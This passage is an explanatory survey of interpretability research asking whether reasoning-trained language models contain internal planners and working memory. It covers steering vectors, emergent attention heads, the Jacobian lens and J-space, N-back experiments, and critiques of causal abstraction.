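If some of the planning happens in the text, training must have taught the model to write useful plans. The skill could be new, or the base model (the model before it learned to reason at length) might already have had it but rarely used it.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to turn base models into reasoning models without retraining them. They first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds according to its activations, such as checking a result or setting a sub-goal. For each kind they then found a steering vector that makes the base model produce it. The combined system writes text like this:

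1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the system writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations indicate which kind of sentence is due.
4. The system adds the corresponding vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

The researchers measured success as the share of the gap between the two models that the system closes:

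recovered = (combined − base) / (reasoning − base)

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the largest base model scored 61.1%, the combined system 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%. The combined system recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 points between the base and reasoning models, or about 60%. Across three sets of maths problems, average recovery was 76% for four models trained purely by reinforcement learning and 11% for four distilled ones. In the reinforcement-learning group, the system steered only 5% to 12% of tokens. When the kind of sentence at each point was chosen at random, recovery in two of these models fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

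Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. But the 76% combines uneven results. The two larger models trained by reinforcement learning recovered about 90% of the gap on easy problems but only 49% to 60% on harder ones. Much of the gap on harder problems could therefore reflect new abilities.

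The reasoning model is also still part of the system. It reads all the text, identifies where the base model is about to go wrong, and selects the kind of sentence to write next. Choosing when to set a sub-goal and when to check a result is a large part of planning, so even if training teaches only this timing, it may still teach the model to plan. The result is evidence against the idea that training built a planner entirely from scratch.

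### New attention heads

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked at attention heads instead of directions. They estimated which heads contribute to a model's answers on hard maths problems before and after training, and called a head "emergent" if it was active only afterwards. (Training doesn't add heads to the network, so these had been there all along in some other role.)

During supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, new attention heads steadily became active, and most stayed active to the end. Distilled models showed a similar pattern. During training with Group Relative Policy Optimization, by contrast, a few heads became active and then inactive, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Few of them were still active at the end, and Park and colleagues conclude that this training mostly makes better use of existing pathways.

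They tested some of the emergent heads by ablation, with mixed results. In a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, removing them lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The 2025 score fell from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same kind of ablation raised the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing heads associated with trivia questions reduced all of the smaller model's scores to zero, which looks like general damage.

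The heads that emerged under reinforcement learning were no more specific. When Park and colleagues halved the output of one group of these heads in the original model, the model's 2024 AIME score fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, but its score on an easier set of problems rose from 56% to 63%. A reasoning component that passed the selectivity test shouldn't interfere with other reasoning in this way.

### Strategic and procedural words

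Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, claim that training separates strategy from execution. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They count the tokens in these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", as planning and all other tokens as execution.

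In most of the models Wang and colleagues trained, execution tokens quickly became more predictable. The variety of planning phrases then grew, along with accuracy and solution length. The researchers interpret this as two overlapping phases, in which the model first masters procedures and then explores strategies.

They used this idea to raise the training credit for planning tokens from A, which every token in an attempt would otherwise get, to A + 0.2 × |A|. In the earlier example with two right answers out of eight, planning tokens in a right attempt would get 0.90 instead of 0.75, and those in a wrong attempt −0.20 instead of −0.25. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 65.1% on the 2025 AIME with this method, compared with 60.0% with ordinary training. The method made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B, which improved slightly on four sets of problems and got slightly worse on two.

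Separating planning phrases from execution phrases doesn't show whether different parts of the network produce them. The definition also leaves out most of what a plan contains. If the bridge agent wrote "let's first find the architect of the town hall", the opening words might count as planning, but the architect and the town hall would count as execution because few other solutions mention them. The improved scores suggest that directing credit to the planning phrases is useful. Giving the same boost to randomly chosen tokens would help show whether the phrases' strategic meaning is the reason, but the main comparisons don't include this test.

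### Where these accounts conflict

*Thinking Sparks!* and *Base Models Know How to Reason* conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that training a network to imitate worked reasoning changes its internal mechanisms more than reinforcement learning does. Wang and colleagues also hold that reinforcement learning rediscovers a structure that the base model learned from human writing.

The two studies disagree about calculation. Wang and colleagues argue that the model makes its basic procedures reliable before it improves its strategy. Park and colleagues found that Group Relative Policy Optimization could make basic arithmetic worse while improving the structure of solutions. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues measured how predictable the execution tokens were, and a model can become more confident in its calculations without becoming more accurate.

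Findings on variety also conflict. Wang and colleagues report a growing range of strategies, whereas Park and colleagues saw some later checkpoints reuse narrow solution patterns. Again the measures differ, since a model could introduce the same method with many different phrases.

Whether reinforcement learning reuses existing parts of a model may also depend on the base model. All four of Venhoff and colleagues' reinforcement-trained models started from Qwen2.5. When Park and colleagues trained a small Llama model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, it activated many new attention heads, in a pattern closer to supervised fine-tuning. They suspect that Llama started out weaker at mathematics and so had more to learn. If that is right, an agent trained to search or to manage its own context could either reuse existing parts or develop new ones, depending on how much of the skill its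 base model had already learned from text.

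## Is there a working memory inside the network?

A reasoning model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back from its context window. But language models also answer some two-step questions without writing anything in between, and then only their activations can hold the intermediate result. Whether this counts as a working memory depends on the definition, and people use at least three.

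### Three things called working memory

| What the term refers to | Example from the bridge agent | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context window | A web page with the dates of both bridges | The size of the window |
| Stored activations that attention can read | The vectors the network computed at each token of that page | The same window, and how well later tokens use what they read |
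| Contents in use at one moment | "North bridge", while the agent picks its next search | An open question |

The text is the easiest to inspect, and some developers train models to edit it. CoALA's working memory belongs here too, since the harness turns it into text. The stored activations are the vectors that attention heads read from earlier tokens. They don't fade, so a date from 50,000 tokens ago is as intact as one from the last sentence. The contents in use are harder to identify, because most of what the network computes at a given token may be unrelated to its next choice.

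In psychology, "working memory" most nearly means the information a person is currently using. To multiply 17 by 4 in your head, you might work out that 4 × 7 is 28, then remember the 28 while you work out 4 × 10. In *Working Memory* (1974), Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a limited-capacity system that both stores and processes information. In its best-known form, their model has a central executive and separate stores for speech sounds and visual material. Bradley Postle, in *Working Memory as an Emergent Property of the Mind and Brain* (2006), argued that the brain has no dedicated system for it. On his view, working memory emerges when attention recruits existing systems for perception, knowledge and action, so keeping a phone number in mind might rely on the same systems as hearing and saying it.

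If Baddeley and Hitch's model applied to a network, some components should specialise in holding information, whereas under Postle's account, components that have other jobs, such as choosing words, could hold it jointly.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report the most detailed search for the contents a model is using in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for activations that Claude models can put into words, then tested what else those activations do. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read. They take no position on whether a model has experiences.

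Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a simple question. If we slightly change the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, how much does each number in the final layer change, at that position and at every later position t′? The answers form a matrix called the Jacobian. A single Jacobian depends heavily on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions and over a thousand prompts:

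J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h_ℓ, they compute

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The product J_ℓ h_ℓ estimates what the activation would contribute to the final layer, and norm rescales it. W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, omits J_ℓ and gives similar results in late layers but is less reliable in earlier ones.

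The lens averages each direction's effect across prompts, so it can miss directions whose effects are large but vary between prompts. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in every prompt, for an average effect of 2. A second raises it by 10 in one prompt out of a hundred and does nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.1. A third raises it by 5 in half the prompts and lowers it by 5 in the others, for an average of 0. The lens finds the first direction easily but misses the third, even though the third has a larger effect on each prompt.

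### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say that token. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so adding enough of them together could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the J-space to points that can be reached by adding positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most.

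They chose this limit by rebuilding real activations from J-lens vectors, adding one vector at a time. After about 25, in the median case, another J-lens vector helped no more than a random direction. Even then, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Its contents are readable only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Before that range, the lens returns mostly noise, and after it, mostly the word the model is about to write.

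To test whether the model uses these contents, the researchers exchange one concept for another. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". They read off how much of each the activation contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V (needed because the two vectors overlap). Then they set

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ switches the two numbers in c. If the activation contains 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap subtracts 3.5 times the "spider" vector and adds 3.5 times the "ant" vector. Whatever is perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

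### Swapping a spider for an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. After the swap, the model's most likely answer is "6".

Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with 50 questions that each have one unspoken intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly. This suggests that the model looks up the number of legs after the point where the swap acts, and makes it less likely that the "spider" vector already contains some of the answer "8".

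They also tried the swap on a couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead. The change from "coming" to "morning" is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. But this is one example, and the swap covers every position, so we can't tell whether the rhyme shaped the whole line or only the word before it.

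A concept like "spider" presumably also has a representation outside the J-space, so the researchers checked which part matters. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the activations from several prompts that implied it in different ways, subtracted the average over all the concepts, and used the result as a probe. They split each probe into a J-space part, which typically explained 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Then they swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

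| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect passes through the J-space. Changing the remainder apparently leads later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, and blocking that route removes most of the effect.

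The J-space has something of a built-in advantage here, because the lens selects directions with a large and consistent influence on the output. But the lens selects the "spider" direction because it makes the model say "spider", while the swap changes the number of legs the model gives. This is fairly strong evidence that a later computation uses this direction as input.

### One representation, several uses

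A working memory should make its contents available for more than one purpose. Gurnee and colleagues therefore made the same swap inside the network for several prompts about France, replacing "France" with "China". Sonnet 4.5 then gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, infers from this that all the answers depend on one shared representation.

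Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling its strength raised this to 101. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words. It mostly failed where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may handle small numbers in some other way, or may represent them with directions that don't match the vectors for number words. A shared representation seems to exist for some concepts, but the J-lens doesn't capture one for every concept the model can reason about.

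### Tasks that bypass the J-space

The same piece of information can matter for one task through the J-space and for another without it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and swapped the language's name for another in the J-space. With a Spanish passage and a swap to "French", the results were:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
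| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to direct questions followed the swap almost every time, while the other two tasks hardly changed. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all four tasks, so a word can appear in the lens without affecting what the model does. But the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens. Attention heads could still read unaltered activations from the passage, which may be enough to continue it.

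A related experiment on line lengths avoids this problem by swapping at every position. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with regular line breaks, it has to track the approximate line length, yet no numbers appear in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and changing every number in the forties to one in the sixties turned the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the length, the same change turned "F" into "S". The change did not move the line breaks. The network evidently stores the length in some other form and copies it into the J-space when a question requires it.

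To show a double dissociation, researchers would also need an intervention outside the J-space that disrupted the line breaks but left the model able to report the length.

### Removing the whole J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, across a range of layers. They left in any direction whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the model could still output what it was about to say. They then tested the altered model on fourteen tasks and compared its results with those of the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5.

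| Effect of the strongest ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near normal | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar |
| Score well below Haiku 4.5's | Two-step questions, analogies, decoding a cipher, trivia, summaries, translation, sonnets |

On the two-step questions, accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The other two tasks used mathematical word problems, and performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. We would expect this if text in the context window can partly replace the contents in use.

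Gurnee and colleagues describe the division as one between automatic and flexible processing, but it also matches a difference in the form of the answer. The tasks in the upper row need a label or a piece of existing text, while those in the lower row need the model to produce its own words. Trivia questions are in the lower row, even though they often take only one step. The ablation also spares only words that the model might say next, so it could remove words that the model needs a little later. Free-form answers would then get worse even if they needed no reasoning. The two-step questions remain good evidence, because the targeted swaps support the same conclusion.

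### How much it can hold, and for how long

Twenty-five active directions is far more than the three or four items that most researchers attribute to human working memory, but part of the difference comes from how one counts. After the model read the single word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "ocean" and other related words, which together make up one idea spread over several vectors.

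Gurnee and colleagues counted separate ideas by having the model read lists of 80 unrelated words. At any comma, only about six of the words already read appeared in the lens, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list changed category, such as from animals to colours, the old category disappeared within a few words. The model could keep two concepts active at once when asked, but it had trouble with multi-step arithmetic while concentrating on something else.

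Sonnet 4.5 can also do simpler sums while doing another task. When asked to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly. Midway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in one set of layers and "seven" in later ones. This resembles the mental multiplication described earlier, in which the model briefly held an intermediate result and then used it.

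Holding information for longer may work differently in a transformer than in people. Gurnee and colleagues point out that attention can retrieve earlier activations when they are needed, so the J-space doesn't have to carry its contents from token to token. In people, the same limited system is thought to both store information and work on it, whereas a transformer's earlier activations can store most of the information, leaving the J-space to hold what is in use.

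One preliminary result suggests that the J-space helps the model connect words that are far apart. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe an experiment in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the two words were far apart, but not when they were adjacent. The model may need the J-space to recognise that the first word matters, even if that word remains available to attention.

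### Objections and limits

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, wrote one of several commentaries that Anthropic invited from specialists in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability. They call the discovery a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The brain sustains its workspace with loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. They also expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the network's processing. Their commentary is not fully independent, because they corresponded with the Anthropic team for several weeks and the team ran some of the experiments in response to their questions.

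Dehaene and Naccache initially objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions smoothly. From about 38% of the way through the network, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of a system with limited capacity, but still consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of people.

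Gurnee and colleagues report several limitations themselves. The lens has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens, and some of its readouts make no sense to a human reader. They don't know how information gets into the J-space, and they can't predict whether a new task will need it. The lens also produces an unstructured list of words. For the bridge agent, it might return "north", "south", "1871" and "1889" without indicating which date belongs to which bridge. The agent has to keep track of those pairings, so if the network binds dates to bridges, it must use some structure that the lens doesn't show.

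There is also a question of how far the tool shapes the results. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens responds to an input direction v with a strength of

a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer, ρ_τ is how steady the effect is across later tokens, and ρ_c is how similar it is across contexts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1. To use invented numbers, a direction with a = 4 and both ρ values at 0.9 scores 3.24, while one with a = 10, ρ_τ = 0.2 and ρ_c = 0.5 scores only 1. None of the three quantities depends on how much of the activations' variance a direction explains, so it isn't surprising that the J-space explains little of that variance.

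The formula also means that the lens favours contents with lasting, consistent effects, so some of the J-space's resemblance to a memory comes from how Gurnee and colleagues looked for it. However, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the strongest effects fall largely on the same token (t′ = t) and at a few particular positions. Ostrow and colleagues leave same-token effects out of their formula, so they may overstate how much the lens selects for persistence. They confirmed their theory's predictions on small transformers trained to track hidden states, and they take no position on whether the J-space is a workspace.

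The swaps used Claude models, whose weights are private. Anthropic has released code for the method and a demonstration on open-weight models through the website Neuronpedia. A word can appear in the lens without the model using it, so a replication would have to repeat the swaps on an open model, not only read the lens. Ostrow and colleagues' experiments on small transformers don't provide a replication, because they test what the lens detects and not how a language model reasons.

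### The N-back task

Psychologists often measure working memory with the N-back task. People see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In 2-back, the final letter of "r, t, k, r" is not a match, because the letter two places earlier is t. The r three places back is a lure, a letter that matches at the wrong distance. People get worse as N increases and make most of their false alarms on lures.

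Language models make the same kinds of error, even though the whole series remains in the context window. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Median d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as models better distinguish matches from non-matches, fell from 2.57 in 1-back to 0.91 in 4-back and 0.52 in 6-back. In 2-back, the models typically accepted 79% of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

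Gong compared two explanations. Attention might be too imprecise to pick out the letter N places back, so that the model reads a neighbouring one, or it might pick out the right letter while the identities of other letters interfere with the decision. Gong identified the attention heads that matter most for the task and checked which letters they attended to when the model made a mistake.

When a model missed a true match, the heads had usually attended to the target. They attended elsewhere in only 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3, and 8% at N = 4. In some misses, the heads' output already favored the wrong answer, and in others, later layers lost the right one.

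In most misses, attention found the right item, but in 91% to 96% of lure errors, a neighbouring line, typically the lure's, received more attention than the target's. Gong attributes this to heads that search for the current letter, which on these trials is at the lure's position. A probe could still tell matches from lures almost perfectly at N = 2 and N = 3, and it correctly identified 95% and 86%, respectively, of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches. The network therefore contained information about where the matching letter was, but its answers made little use of it.

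Gong then intervened on the models at N = 2 to N = 4:

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Replace the output of the ten most important heads with its average | −0.93 |
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half the letter information from every earlier item except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove a random set of directions of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter information | −1.54 |

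For Qwen2.5-14B, removing the competing letters raised d′ in 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, well above its normal 2-back score of 2.42. Gong concludes that interference causes the errors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researcher has to tell the procedure which letter is the target. Blurring every other letter would therefore also help a model that was attending to the wrong one, since the lure would no longer look like a match. The small gain from sharpening attention and the results for misses are stronger evidence for interference.

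Earlier studies had made both explanations plausible. Gong and Zhang (2024) attributed the decline in a transformer with a single attention layer to imprecise attention. Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the errors of pretrained models lean towards recent items, and that suppressing letter information can help. Hu and Lewis (2025) raised the separate problem that weaker models may drift into an easier task. Gong checked for this and found it in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or above.

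Limited capacity can't fully explain the pretrained models' difficulty with N-back. Small two-layer transformers trained from scratch on the task did equally well at every N with most ways of encoding position. The architecture can therefore solve the task, and the difficulty comes from what the pretrained models learned.

### Does the name fit?

Making similar errors on the N-back task is a poor reason to say that a network has working memory in the human sense. Like people, Gong's one-layer transformers get worse as N increases, but mainly because of how their attention responds to letters. A state-space model, which has a different design, also gets worse. If a declining score were enough, all of these models would have working memory in the human sense, regardless of how they worked internally.

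Similar mechanisms are a better reason to say that the network has a working memory. On some accounts of human working memory, people keep the items but have trouble using one while others compete with it. Gong's results fit those accounts fairly well. They fit less well with the idea of a few slots that fill up, because a language model still has every letter. But interference can arise in any system that mixes several items in the same activations, so the similarity helps explain why errors occur but is little evidence about whether the network has a memory component.

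Baddeley and Hitch's model of working memory fits only in part, since the stored activations hold most of the information while the J-space contains what the network is using. Postle's account is closer, because the network seems to remember using parts that also serve other purposes. Attention selects from activations that the network had already computed to predict text, and the directions that carry the result also dispose the model to say particular words.

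The J-space contains functional parts by the tests used for planners. Researchers can decode a concept, replace it, and get a sensible answer about the replacement, while some other abilities stay intact. Generality is weaker, with 76 successes in 192 trials. Calling the J-space a separate module would go too far, although a small group of attention heads seems to specialise in moving its contents between tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues planted a concept in the J-space and asked the model what it noticed, the model named the concept 54% of the time. Removing the top 1% of these heads reduced that rate to 9%, but changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. Removing random heads changed that token at 2% of positions and didn't reduce the reports.

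Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a base model that had only learned to predict text, so training on whole tasks didn't create it. Later training did change what it contained. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the trained assistant's J-space showed "dangerous" while the model was still processing the message, whereas the base model's showed only words like "pain". An agent trained by reward may likewise inherit a working memory from its base model and learn what to put in it.

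## Are the labels only descriptions?

Researchers who call the J-space a working memory, or the Sokoban network's path channels a planner, are applying an old word to a pattern they found in a network. A sceptic can accept their experiments but take a descriptive view of the labels. On this view, "planner" and "memory" summarise what an end-to-end trained agent does without naming anything inside its model, just as a commentator can call the stock market nervous without believing that it feels anxiety.

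### Who holds the descriptive view?

Nobody seems to have defended this view in full. Sang and colleagues come close when they define the newer agent's policy as "monolithic", but they still organise their survey around planning, tool use and memory. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the deflationary view that language models only match statistical patterns in text. But that view is about understanding, and a network could contain a planner without understanding anything. Other researchers have criticised the methods for finding parts in networks, but they don't draw a conclusion about agents.

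Put together, these pieces make a reasonable case:

1. Engineers built the planner and the memory into pipeline agents, so the names were true by construction. Training by reward gives no similar reason to expect such parts.
2. An end-to-end trained agent has a single policy, and that policy is enough to predict everything it does.
3. Researchers who look inside usually start with a label, and their methods are flexible enough to find a match for it in almost any network.
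4. The labels are therefore convenient summaries of behaviour.

The view that the labels are only descriptions is most plausible if it accepts that parts of the harness, such as a search engine or a file of notes, are real, because an engineer can remove them. It should also accept that the network may have plenty of structure of its own, as long as that structure doesn't match terms from psychology and older software. To answer this version, researchers need to find structure that fits the label better than it fits other descriptions.

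### What a single policy leaves open

The formula π_agent ≡ π_θ contains no planner, but many different mechanisms can produce the same policy. A pipeline agent also produces an action for every situation, so we could write its whole behaviour as one policy. The formula would then omit the planner, even though the code still contained one.

Beckmann and Queloz also argue that we can learn little about how a model predicts the next token from the fact that it was trained to do so. They give the example of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right. It answers the training examples correctly both before and after the change, but uses a different mechanism. The network typically becomes simpler, by measures such as the length of its shortest possible description.

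They also expect a language model to use several kinds of mechanism side by side, including memorised text, rules of thumb and compact circuits. A label could then be accurate for one task and only a description for another. Gemma-2-2B may be an example, since it planned in some programs but improvised its rhyme for the carrot couplet.

The argument from a single policy does establish the weaker point that the definition is no evidence that modules exist. Sang and colleagues write that training internalises planning in the model's parameters. This could mean that the model has learned to plan or that it has acquired a planning module. Success on tasks that need planning establishes only the first.

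### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually performed better. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

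Sutton's bitter lesson is a good reason not to build an agent's planner by hand, but it doesn't imply that training won't produce one. Consistent with this lesson, the general-purpose DRC easily beat a network whose structure mirrored a classical planning algorithm in Sokoban. Yet networks with the DRC's design turned out to store and revise plans.

Sutton's second point is closer to the descriptive view. He considers the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them, such as in terms of space or objects. This is advice about what to build into a system, but it also suggests that simple labels will leave out most of what a trained network does. Experiments can check this one network at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues found a clear meaning for most channels in the Sokoban network. Nobody has a comparably complete account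 of a large language model, so Sutton could still be right about those.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

The more serious arguments concern the methods. A common way to look for parts is to propose an algorithm and check whether the network carries it out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out a formal standard for this check and illustrate it with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of shapes and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does.

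A natural algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second does (B₂), then compares the two results. If a network uses this algorithm, something in it should correspond to B₁. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues construct by hand, it is a pair of units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers that stand for the first two shapes. If the shapes match, both units are 0. If they don't, one of the units is positive. B₁ is therefore "yes" exactly when h₁ = h₂.

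For a general definition, let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm matches the network if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, if we alter the network, run it and translate the result, we get the same answer as if we had made the corresponding change to the algorithm and run that. This relation is called causal abstraction.

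Researchers usually test it with a systematic form of activation patching. If the input is circle, circle, star, moon, the correct answer is "no" because only one pair matches. Suppose we replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from an input whose first pair differs. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should become "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. For the agent researching the railway bridges, the value to swap might be which bridge is older.

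### Thousands of perfect explanations

Even if an algorithm gets a perfect score on this test, other algorithms may also fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. We can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods always give the same outputs, so we'd have to look inside the network to tell which one it uses. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit.

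They tried two strategies. The first was to look for circuits that could compute XOR on their own, then work out which logic gate each unit could represent. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. The second was to start with two candidate algorithms and look for groups of units that matched them under interventions. This gave 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

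Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

How much this matters for the labels depends on how the explanations differ. Many might differ only in which units they assign to the same algorithm. The algorithm's parts would then still be fair labels, though we wouldn't know where to find them. But the XOR network also matched two different algorithms perfectly, and a researcher who had tried only one would have reported it as the network's method. Similarly, someone who tests only the hypothesis that an agent contains a planner could get a perfect score even though another description fits the network equally well.

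This kind of ambiguity arises easily with XOR, which has only four possible inputs and so offers few ways to tell two explanations apart. A claim about an agent's planner has to hold for many more inputs, which could rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this idea. When they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to go away in language models needs to show why it would.

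Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict and control an agent may likewise accept two different accounts of it. Someone who wants to know whether the agent really has a planner has to choose between them, and according to Méloux and colleagues, picking the simplest explanation isn't enough to single one out.

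### Maps that fit almost anything

The map between network and algorithm can cause a worse problem. Two hypothetical networks answer four questions about the town's bridges. The questions differ in which bridge is older and in what the user wants to know about it.

| Older bridge | User wants | Activation in network 1 | Activations in network 2 | Arbitrary label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Designer | 0.2 | (1, 1) | P |
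| North | Date | 0.7 | (1, −1) | Q |
| South | Designer | 0.9 | (−1, 1) | Q |
| South | Date | 0.4 | (−1, −1) | P |

Network 1 has a different number for each question, in no particular order. A researcher can still write a lookup table that translates 0.2 into "north, designer", 0.9 into "south, designer", and so on. To swap "north" for "south" in the first question, the researcher replaces 0.2 with 0.9, and the network outputs the name of the south bridge's designer. Every such swap works, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But each swap only replaces the network's whole state for one question with its whole state for another.

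The same method works for the arbitrary label in the last column. A second lookup table translates 0.2 into "P, designer" and 0.9 into "Q, designer", and swapping P for Q also succeeds every time. If we allow any map, network 1 represents P and Q just as well as it represents the older bridge.

In Network 2, by contrast, the first number encodes the older bridge, and changing its sign swaps north and south without changing the second number. No single direction encodes P and Q this way, because each label covers two opposite corners of a square. A test that allows only linear maps therefore accepts "older bridge" and rejects the arbitrary P/Q label.

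Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this result. If the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm can match any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
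- The steps of the algorithm can follow the order of the layers.
- The network gets the task right.

In their experiments, the match didn't require the last assumption. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate value, which records the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. Those models contained no solution, so training the map must have supplied it.

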